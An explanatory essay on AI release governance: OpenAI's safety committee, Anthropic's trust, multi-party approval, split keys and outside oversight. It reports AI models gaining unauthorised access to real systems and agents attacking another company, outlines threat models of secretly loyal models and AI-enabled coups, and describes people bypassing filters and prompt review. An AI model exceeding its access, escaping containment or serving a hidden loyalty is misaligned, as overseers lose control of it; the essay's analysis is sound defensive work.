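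The nonprofit has its own financial interest, since it owns about 26% of OpenAI, a holding that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. The directors cannot keep this money, which is meant for charitable work, but a director who hopes to spend it on curing diseases has a respectable reason to want the company to grow. In this respect OpenAI's structure falls short of the ideal of having launches judged by a body with no stake in them.

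The agreements address the overlap in three ways. The SSC's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training, given by outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer, on their separate duties. Within a year of the restructuring, the nonprofit had to have at least one director besides the SSC's chair who did not sit on the company's board. Delaware's statement words this requirement as two such directors, including the chair.

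In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He also attends meetings of the company's board as a nonvoting observer. This appears to satisfy the requirement, about seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, or how to make AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He had also been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

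The recusals mentioned in the announcement apply to Christiano's other job, as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. He will take no part there in matters related to OpenAI or in any evaluation of models. The recusals do not limit what he may do on the SSC, but they mean the government can no longer use him to evaluate models.

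Christiano is unlikely to treat the committee's work as a formality. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, though he stressed that these estimates were subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

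His arrival also ended the nonprofit's reliance on Kolter as its only director without a seat on the company's board. Kolter could have resigned, fallen ill or come to agree with management. Whether the two of them can halt a release depends on the committee's size and voting rule, and they may still need the support of directors who sit on both boards.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus describes a structure that gives ordinary investors little control. A special Class T share gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) its power over a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Class A shares that the public can buy carry the remaining 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

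Each founder who remains with the company has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can direct it, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot do so alone. The founders' control starts to lapse once two or fewer of them, or of their successors, are left. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report on a draft of the filing, the trust elects four directors. The founders and the Class A stockholders elect the other three, who include Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president and board chair.

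The trust's four directors are a narrow majority on a board of seven. If the board decides by simple majority and the other three directors oppose halting a release, all four must vote for the halt. It fails if one of them is ill, because the vote is then tied at three to three, or if one changes their mind, because the vote is then four to three against. Each of the four would then be necessary to stop the release, as Marcus was when only he could suspend his company's model.

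The trust has no direct power over the chief executive. It can replace the directors it appoints, and a new board majority could dismiss Amodei, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found nothing in the prospectus that lets the trust dismiss him itself. An Anthropic spokesperson said much the same in 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

Anthropic intended the trust to influence the company indirectly. It expected the board, with a majority of directors answerable to the trust, to make the most consequential decisions, and it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary business. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim. A good argument for this design is that trustees who meet occasionally are badly placed to understand each new model,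 whereas directors have legal duties to the company and much better access to its staff. If the trust picks good directors, it may seldom need a veto. The difficulty arises when a release is imminent and the trustees disagree with the directors they picked.

In April 2026, the trust gained more power to review the process. Anthropic gave it regular briefings, the right to ask for an external review of a Risk Report, and a say over who carries it out. These changes make the trust less likely to rely on management alone for information.

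The trust comes closest to a veto when Anthropic relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument, since the company then needs the trust's approval as well as the board's. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists this commitment among those for special cases. But executives largely control which argument goes into the Risk Report. If they conclude instead that the model is safe in absolute terms, not just in comparison with its competitors, the company doesn't need the trust's approval, even if the trustees think the conclusion is wrong.

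The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Neither works for Anthropic, which gives them some independence, but nothing in the published accounts of the prospectus suggests that they can halt a release on their own, as the SSC can at OpenAI.

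Stokel-Walker observed that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final word on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told him that he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy partly answers this question by giving the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but it requires them to ask the directors first only in the marginal-risk cases.

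### Who can overrule the trust

Under the original terms of Anthropic's trust, a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority was to grow over time. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design these terms as Anthropic's outside lawyers, described them in 2023 in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic called the stockholders' power a failsafe for an experimental structure. This is sensible, because trustees who chose their own successors and turned out to be foolish would otherwise be almost impossible to remove.

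The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the 2026 filing as allowing the founders to assemble that supermajority and overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees hold a separate class of share, and their votes on certain special matters depend almost entirely on how much of their stock they have pledged to charity. This may give more votes to people who care less about their own wealth, but they still work for the founders. On this reading, the trust is well protected against outside investors but less so against the people it is supposed to check. Employees may not side with the trust, since OpenAI's staff backed Altman against the board in 2023.

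Anthropic's founders still have less power than a single controlling founder. The Straits Times contrasts the company with SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and whose public offering concentrated power in Elon Musk. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta. A board at such a company can adopt any safety policy, including a veto for a committee of outsiders, but the founder can replace directors who try to enforce it. Other investors can do little more than complain. Activist shareholders raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years, and the company resisted them until August 2026, when it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns. The case shows how long a founder-controlled company can resist its own investors, though it did not concern the release of an AI model.

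Anthropic has moved away from this model by giving the trust a majority of the board and requiring four of its seven founders to agree on how to vote. But it is easy to overestimate how much protection the number of founders provides. They left OpenAI together, have worked closely for years and own similar amounts of stock, so the same misjudgement could easily affect all of them.

### Whether part-time outsiders can judge a release

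The SSC's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it has hired people to make grants. In September 2026 the nonprofit also had no chief executive of its own. A committee like this may receive hundreds of pages on a new model shortly before the planned launch. It could ask for a delay, as the SSC has done, but without staff it may not know what in those pages would justify one.

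The nonprofit can fix this. The California memorandum requires the company to give it, free of charge, the staff and other resources it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Employees on loan from the company would know its systems well, but they would expect to return to work for the managers whose decisions they had examined. The nonprofit could avoid this problem by hiring its own experts, and its holdings are large enough to pay for them. Even five full-time specialists would make the veto considerably more credible.

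Dependence on management for information is harder to fix. The SSC's chair receives the same information as the company's directors, but this does not help if management has told the directors nothing or has not understood the problem itself. OpenAI staff took from May to July 2026 to understand the behaviour of the AI agents that attacked another company, Hugging Face, and it is not publicly known whether anyone informed the SSC of the early signs. At Anthropic, the trustees can request any information reasonably suited to their purpose but, as Morley and colleagues explained, the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid effort far out of proportion to the benefit. Each exception is reasonable in itself, but management is the first to judge whether it applies.

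Some critics doubt that the trustees have the right expertise. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust had four members in July 2026: Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge. thezvi thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Whether this is a fault depends on which power the trustees are using. People with broad experience of institutions may be very good at choosing directors, but judging whether a model's safeguards will withstand a skilled attacker requires different knowledge. If Anthropic gave the trust a general veto, the trust would need different trustees or expert staff.

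The overseers' independence also depends on who chooses them. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Frazier called the reliance on a handful of people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and said that the founders' part in the choice could either help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The trustees have since elected their own successors, and as of July 2026 Shah is the only one of the first five among the four trustees. The founders' direct influence has therefore faded, but some remains because the trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about each appointment, and an unwelcome candidate may never reach a vote.

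Anthropic's trustees have one clear advantage over the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, which is that they have less to gain from a release. They are independent of the company's management and investors and hold no equity in it, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced Bernanke's appointment. The Class T share also has no economic rights. At OpenAI, two directors who joined both boards after the restructuring, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers. This does not prove that either would favour a release, but they are odd choices for a body that is valuable because it is separate from the business. OpenAI's nonprofit does, however, have more power over a release. A company could combine that power with the trustees' independence by giving a committee of people like them, with staff of their own, the SSC's power to halt a release.

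Critics of a veto also worry that people with nothing to gain from a launch may refuse too often. If a model causes a disaster, the public will blame whoever let it through, but few people will notice the patients who went without a treatment because a committee held back a research model for a year. It would help to require the committee to give its reasons, say what evidence would change its mind, and decide again by a fixed date. An occasional unnecessary delay seems acceptable where the possible harm is very large and irreversible. It is probably not acceptable for a small update to a hosted model, so a sensible veto would not cover every release.

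None of these reforms would help with actions that never reach the board. Dana, the engineer who copied model weights to a partner's badly protected servers, did not need a director's permission, and even a fully independent board would have learned of the transfer after it had finished. Only the company's own computer systems could have stopped her, by requiring a second person's approval before the transfer started.

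## The view that no one should be able to act alone

Supporters of the third view want a company's computer systems to block any dangerous operation until several people have approved it. These operations include copying weights, rewriting a live model's instructions and switching off its filters. A written rule does not stop someone whose account has permission to do these things.

A company can accept this argument without distrusting anyone in particular. An insider may make an honest mistake, as Dana did, give in to blackmail, have a password stolen, or intend to steal the model. The company cannot easily tell these cases apart beforehand, because in each the same account issues the same command. A second approver offers some protection against all of them.

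This control should apply to senior people at least as much as to junior ones. A chief executive seldom has a login that can copy model weights, but can order an engineer who has one to copy them, and few engineers would refuse. If the system requires a second approval no matter who gave the order, the safeguard doesn't depend on the engineer having the courage to refuse.

### An AI workforce that answers to one leader

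*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most serious reason for including the chief executive. In the past, people who seized power needed soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep the offices running, and any of them could refuse, desert or warn others. If AI systems can do this work, a leader needs far fewer people to cooperate, and this check on power disappears without anyone voting to remove it.

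The paper describes three ways this could happen. A leader could build an AI workforce that obeys the leader personally, whatever the law or the institution requires. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave normally in tests but serve that person after a government or an army had adopted it. Or a small group could keep the strongest model for itself and use it to plan strategy, develop weapons or break into computer systems, while everyone else had weaker ones. The people who could try this include the heads of AI companies, heads of state and military commanders.

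Each route involves operations that a company's systems could block or record. Planting a secret loyalty requires changing training data or code, and using a model privately without its safeguards requires starting that version and giving it computing power. If either step needs several people's approval, a leader has to recruit them first, which restores part of the old check.

The argument is a forecast that depends on how far AI can replace human cooperation and on whether one developer gets well ahead of the rest. If several companies have comparable models, none of their leaders has exclusive access to those capabilities. But a company needs most of the same controls to guard against theft and accidents, so it loses little by applying them to its chief executive even if the forecast is wrong. The paper also concerns small groups, which is more awkward for supporters of the third view,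 because two-person approval achieves very little if the leader has chosen both people.

### What each control prevents

Banks, cloud providers and software companies already use most of the controls that an AI developer would need.

| Control | How it works | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | Whoever requests or builds something cannot approve it | People overlook or hide their own mistakes |
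| Multi-party authorisation | An operation runs only after two or more different people approve it | One person, or a thief with one account, copies the weights |
| Temporary access | Permission covers one task and expires within hours | Old permissions pile up, and forgotten accounts stay powerful |
| Hardware keys | The user has to touch a small physical device | Someone with a stolen password approves a request from elsewhere |
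| Mandatory code review | The system rejects a change until another engineer has approved that exact version | One person makes a harmful change to the software |
| Limits on outgoing data | The network blocks unapproved destinations and caps the speed of transfers | A large file leaves before anyone notices |
| Signed model files | Servers load a model only if its digital signature is valid | Someone alters a model or swaps it for another |
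| Tamper-evident logs | Any later change to a record is visible | Someone acts and then erases the evidence |
| Emergency access with later review | One person can act at once, which alerts others and leads to a review | The approvers are absent when something has to stop |

Anthropic's *Frontier model security* recommends multi-party authorisation, a design in which "no person has persistent access to production-critical environments". Anyone who needs access must ask a coworker for it, give a business reason, and accept a time limit. Anthropic wrote that large technology companies already used this pattern widely and that AI developers without their resources could adopt it too.

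Separation of duties and multi-party authorisation overlap, but a company can have one without the other. If two engineers write a faulty transfer program together and then both approve its use, the company has multi-party authorisation without separation of duties, because no one else has checked the program.

Hardware keys have become more useful now that AI agents do much of their work through employees' accounts. An agent can fill in a request and write a persuasive reason for it, but it cannot physically touch the key.

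Limits on outgoing data matter for the same reason, because a model can itself be an insider threat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their cybersecurity safeguards, as the tests required, and reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in an outside organisation's test environment. A separate block on outgoing traffic, controlled by different staff, might well have contained the models.

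### One request to copy weights

Suppose Dana's company rebuilds its systems after her accident, and a year later she has to copy a model's weights to a new data centre. Her account no longer has standing access to the weights, so she files a request that states the model, the destination, the reason and the proposed hours for the transfer. She attaches the record of the decision to use the new site.

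The system sends the request to two other people. One works in security and confirms that the data centre has passed its inspection. The other works on the team responsible for the model and confirms that the company has decided on the move and that both sides have signed the contract. Neither of them reports to Dana's manager, and the system does not let Dana approve her own request. Each approver sees the exact file and destination on the screen and touches a hardware key to agree. In the original accident, an approver would have discovered at this point that there was no signed contract, provided that they really looked for one and did not leave it to the other approver.

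These approvals allow a transfer program to send one copy of the weights to one address within the next four hours, without giving the weights to Dana. Engineers other than the program's author have reviewed it, and the system runs only the version they approved.

The network now opens a route to the new data centre. If the weights take up two terabytes, and the company normally limits traffic out of its protected servers to 100 megabits per second, an unapproved copy would take about 44 hours to leave, giving the monitoring team time to notice a steady stream of data to an unfamiliar destination. The approved route runs at 10 gigabits per second, so Dana's transfer takes 27 minutes.

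The file travels encrypted. When it arrives, the new servers calculate its fingerprint, a short number that would almost certainly differ if even one digit of the file had changed. They load the model only if this number matches the fingerprint in the company's digital signature, so they reject a file that was damaged on the way or deliberately altered.

The log has recorded every step, and each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone later rewrote the third entry, its fingerprint would no longer match the one stored in the fourth. A separate team keeps its own copy of the log so the people who run the transfer system cannot replace the whole record. The permission expires after four hours. The next day, a reviewer compares the log with Dana's request and checks that the transfer left no stray copies.

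All this would be far too slow in an emergency. On the Saturday when Marcus was on his flight, emergency access would have let any member of the duty staff suspend the model alone and justify the decision on Monday. An alarm would have gone to several colleagues at the same time. A company should offer emergency access for suspending a model or disconnecting a server, but not for sending the weights somewhere new. It is hard to think of an emergency in which one person must do that without asking anybody, and allowing it would restore the single point of failure the company set out to remove.

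### Splitting a key among several people

If a model's weights are encrypted, the secret to guard is no longer a very large file but a small key, which is a long secret number. A thief can't use the weights without the key, but anyone who holds the whole key can unlock them alone. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a secret, such as this key, among *n* people so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

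The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Suppose that the secret is 7 and that the company wants any two of three people to be able to recover it. It picks a random slope, in this case 3, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. It does the arithmetic modulo 11, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11. Each person receives one point on the line:

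- f(1) = 7 + 3 = 10
- f(2) = 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. The first two holders can subtract their shares to get the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from x = 1 then gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The second and third holders also get a slope of 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from x = 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is again 7 modulo 11. The first and third holders' shares are two steps apart and differ by 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, so the slope is again 3 and the secret is 7.

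A single holder cannot even narrow the secret down. The first holder knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 10 modulo 11. If the slope is 0, the secret is 10; if the slope is 1, the secret is 9; and so on. Since the company chose the slope at random, all eleven possible secrets are equally likely.

To require *k* people, the company uses a curve with more terms:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

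Here *s* is the secret, the *a* values are random, and *p* is a prime number larger than both *s* and *n*. It takes *k* points to determine such a curve. A real system uses a prime so large that nobody could find the key by trying every possibility.

With *k* = 3 and *n* = 5, the company can lose two shares and still open the file, and two dishonest holders cannot open it. But three absent or unwilling holders can keep it shut. This suits the stored backup of an unreleased model, which nobody needs in a hurry, but would work very poorly for an off-switch. The company also has to create the key inside secure equipment and destroy the original after dividing it, because anyone who saw the whole key could open the file alone.

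### Why a running model needs other protection

A split key protects much less once a model is in use. There is no practical way to run a large model while its weights stay encrypted, so somebody has to unlock the file and load it onto the chips. A company with many customers keeps its models loaded on a large number of machines, day and night. The safety of the weights then depends on who can control those machines, however many people it took to unlock the file.

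Some newer processors offer partial protection through confidential computing. They encrypt data in memory to keep the machine's own administrators from reading it, and a company can set its systems to release a key only to a processor that has proved it is running approved software. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists a study of using this technique throughout model development as one of the candidates, in February 2026, for the company's long-term security research. By April, Anthropic had chosen two other projects.

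People can also misuse a running model without touching its weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key that let them send requests to Anthropic's models, which they used outside their assigned work. One of the models, Mythos Preview, was available this way for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody had taken any weights, so even perfect protection of them would not have prevented the misuse.

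The instructions given to a live model are even easier to change. Most chatbots have a system prompt, text that the developer places before every conversation and users do not normally see. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and Grok began to give users controversial theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day, xAI announced that it had investigated and reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, and attributed that change to a former OpenAI employee, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*.

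In a statement quoted at length in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI admitted that someone had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. The company promised additional checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and said it would set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

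The case is good evidence for the third view, because a written procedure existed and did not stop the change. If an employee can put a new prompt into use without the reviewer's approval, the review is voluntary in practice. The promised checks would fix this if xAI's systems now reject any prompt without approval. Publishing the prompts is a weaker safeguard, since it helps outsiders only if the published text is the text Grok uses. The monitoring team can act only after users have seen the answers.

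It is unclear which checks xAI introduced. In July 2025, two months after the promise, the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked the company this question. The letter also concerned Holocaust denial by Grok, which xAI had attributed to the May change. A developer could answer without helping an attacker by stating how many people must approve a change and whether the system enforces that rule.

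### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval among the protections for "unreleased model weights", which presumably include the weights of models that customers can use but not download. OpenAI also encrypts these weights, keeps detailed logs of access to them, and requires staff to use multi-factor authentication. It runs models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing connections by default, and has both staff and outsiders test its security.

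The framework does not specify how many approvers are needed, which operations need them, or who runs the approval system. One of OpenAI's internal models got onto the internet in 2026, so the restriction on outgoing connections either failed or did not apply in that case.

In October 2024, Anthropic gave more detail about the controls it planned for a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It intended to remove permanent, high-privilege access to model weights. Staff would need a stated reason, a colleague's approval and a hardware device to get temporary access, with as few permissions as possible. A second engineer would have to review changes to production code. Researchers would get tools that let them work without direct access to the weights. Anthropic also planned to place fake weights on its systems to set off an alarm if anyone opened them.

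These plans were not binding, but the company carried out at least some of them. In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic listed two-party authorisation, formal procedures for changes, controls on the software that employees' computers can run, and limits on the speed of outgoing data.

In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of people the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of the policy, dated 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has permanent access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered "basic" insider risk, from employees who did not have this access and could not request it.

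"Sophisticated" is misleading here, because the definition depends on access, not skill or intent. Dana would have been a sophisticated insider on the day of her mistake, and would still be one under the rebuilt system, because she can request access. Two-party authorisation applies to precisely this group, but the change allowed Anthropic to meet its own standard without showing that such controls would stop them. The exclusion is large because these insiders have the best opportunity to take the weights.

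Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, from July, commits the company to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and adds much stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Under these recommendations, once AI can do the work of a large team of top researchers, or dramatically speed it up, even malicious insiders with the most access should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls or monitoring for all staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", and specifically mentions the danger of someone modifying a model without authorisation.

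This is close to what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want, but Anthropic does not promise to do it regardless of what other companies do. Its commitment is firmer if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument, along the lines of the recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development if necessary. The condition is well chosen, because a company with a long lead is the one whose leader would have the most exclusive access. However, Anthropic itself judges whether it has such a lead.

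Anthropic's own plans rely more on detection. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) aims to have central records of all critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. It already signs all the text that passes between its internal systems as tokens, the small units that models read and write. So far the signing has caught one rare and harmless fault. The company has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers really come from a particular set of weights, which would extend the idea of a signed file to a model in use.

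### Progress since RAND's security levels

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which gave the industry a common scale. It has five security levels, and each describes the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy target |
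| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies, when the weights are a top priority |

RAND's level numbers do not correspond to Anthropic's. RAND's SL3 includes insider threats, whereas ASL-3, as Anthropic defined it in 2025, excluded every insider with access to the relevant systems. Equating the two would therefore overstate Anthropic's commitment.

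No official table of results exists, so the best guide to companies' security levels is informed opinion. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4. The speaker stressed that companies do not state their level publicly. In 2026, the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* put leading companies at roughly SL3, which would not be enough against a determined state. These estimates suggest some progress, but neither shows that a particular company can stop a dishonest engineer. The contractors' use of Mythos Preview is also a reason to doubt the more generous one.

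The highest level is still a target. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to turn RAND's description into requirements for data centres. Anthropic has tested part of what this might involve by building a prototype of its main systems under extreme security, to find out how much such measures would slow its staff down. In May 2026 the company was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, although it had put off work on the matching physical security.

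Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and its policy recommends security of roughly SL4 by then. The company aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. If both dates hold, it could have a model this capable for several months before it finishes the improvements, unless it delays the model.

Even perfect control of the weights would not protect what employees know. A later RAND report covers algorithmic insights, which are discoveries about how to build and train better models. These insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across many people and documents, and requiring a second person's approval can't control what an engineer remembers. But RAND found that practical steps could greatly reduce the risk, and that most leading developers might already be taking the simpler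 ones.

### Who can change the approval system

An approval system has administrators, who decide which operations need approval and who may give it. If one administrator can add a friend to the list of approvers or reduce the number of required signatures from two to one, the company still has a single point of failure, now in the administration of the approval system, which fewer people think about.

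Changes to the approval rules should therefore need several approvals themselves. The administrators should not belong to the team that asks for access, and the system should report every rule change to people outside the security department. It also helps to delay any reduction in the number of approvers by, for example, three days, so that a director who hears about it on the first day has time to object. Additional restrictions can take effect at once, because they are easy to reverse.

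A chief executive is harder to constrain because the administrators are employees. Suppose the chief executive tells the head of security to remove an approver who keeps refusing requests. The order looks like an ordinary staffing decision, and the head of security could be fired for disobeying it. A chief executive who can get the rules changed this way can still act alone, in two steps instead of one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have explained publicly whether its chief executive could do this. Anthropic's recommendation about controls on the CEO shows that it takes the danger seriously, but does not identify who would be in charge of those controls.

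A company could give one of the required signatures to someone the chief executive cannot dismiss. At OpenAI this could be a member of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and at Anthropic a trustee or a director elected by the trust. This person would sign only for rare operations, such as publishing weights, giving a partner a full copy, or changing the approval rules, and not for routine transfers between data centres. The company could also require the board's consent before anyone dismisses the head of security.

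This would also strengthen the second view, that an independent board should have a veto. If the system that publishes the weights requires the committee's signature, staff could not use it to publish a model after the committee had voted to stop the release. Each release would then need the committee's approval, rather than going ahead unless the committee halted it, which seems more appropriate for an irreversible step such as publication.

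Opponents object that researchers start thousands of experiments, and that requiring two signatures for each would either slow a company's work badly or teach people to approve everything without reading it. The objection is sound for ordinary experiments, which is why Anthropic's plan to give researchers tools without direct access to the weights is sensible. If few people ever need the weights themselves, a company can be strict with those who do. The objection is much less persuasive for a transfer that takes place a few times a year, where an afternoon's delay does almost no harm.

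Technical controls cannot ensure that an authorised decision is wise. If the lawyers had signed the contract, every approver in Dana's company could have followed the rules and still sent a dangerous model to a careless partner. The approvers check that the company has made the decision, and they usually have neither the time nor the expertise to reconsider it. Somebody still has to decide what the system should allow, which is a good reason to combine the third view with one of the others.

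Anyone can hold a share of a split key. A company could give one to a court-appointed trustee, a government agency or another outside body, and set *k* high enough that its own staff could not unlock a stored model without outside help. Most companies would strongly dislike this. But if all five holders work for the same company, own its stock and depend on the same chief executive, they may not act independently in a crisis, even though the software counts them separately.

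## The view that the company should not have the last word

The holders of a split key may all work for one company, as do most of the people who take part in a release decision. The chief executive, the safety advisers, the security staff and many of the directors benefit when the company does well. Even Anthropic's trustees, who own no stock, learn about a new model mainly from the company that wants to sell it. If a whole company persuades itself that a model is safe, all its internal checks can fail for the same reason. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with the Boeing 737 MAX. The regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people.

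Even a company with perfect judgement can block only its own releases. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, no regulator could have required Anthropic to hold the model back or prevented it from releasing the model widely. Anthropic's caution may have given defenders some time, but it did not stop OpenAI from going ahead five months later with Astra, its first model with Critical hacking ability.

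Many people in the industry accept this argument. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. The companies cannot easily control it among themselves, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. On this view, someone outside the companies has to be able to refuse a release by any developer.

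### From publication to contract to law

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three steps toward this goal. A company begins by publishing who can stop what, naming the person who holds each power and anyone who can override them. It records each important decision, including any objections, before acting on it. For every new generation of models, it also publishes how long the model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. Finally, it states what must be finished before it may start the next stage. A company could do all this alone within weeks, without revealing how its models work.

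To pass the paper's test, each answer must include a name, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an admission that nobody has done so. OpenAI's announcements about Astra would fail because they do not name the person who accepted the residual risk.

Next comes a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop certain actions. An independent team would work inside the company, and its pay would come from a fund to which all the participating developers contribute, so that no company pays its own supervisors. The team would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The person holding the stop would not report to the chief executive. They could use it against three kinds of action:

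- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment

The stops on training and release would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed, because otherwise the first to sign would fall behind.

The final step is law, with licences, compulsory reporting and sanctions. According to the paper, a contract is not enough because a company facing a stop on years of work could withdraw from the agreement, restructure, or move the work to another country. But a contract can be in place much sooner than a law. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members and suspended or expelled those that failed, and statute later took over this role.

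For now the paper asks companies only for publication, which by itself would not stop any release. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies keeping such records. The contract is the more important proposal. OpenAI's memorandum with California shows how to make such a contract harder to escape, because the company cannot end the memorandum without the state's consent. The memorandum gives OpenAI's nonprofit the power to halt a release, but a similar agreement could give that power to someone with no connection to the company.

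### What the companies offered in September 2026

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei said the evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He called on governments to require the same of other leading developers.

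His competitors responded quickly. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He welcomed the idea of federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026) reported that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body to test frontier models before release.

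These offers are useful, but an evaluator with a desk and a company laptop can only observe and report. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. They found no AI developer that had said who outside the company could stop anything. Musk's reviewers would understand the models very well, but would also benefit from a competitor's delay and from seeing its work early.

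Other influential people rejected all outside limits. CBS News reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, said the companies should manage any safety risks themselves, and that Trump called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax".

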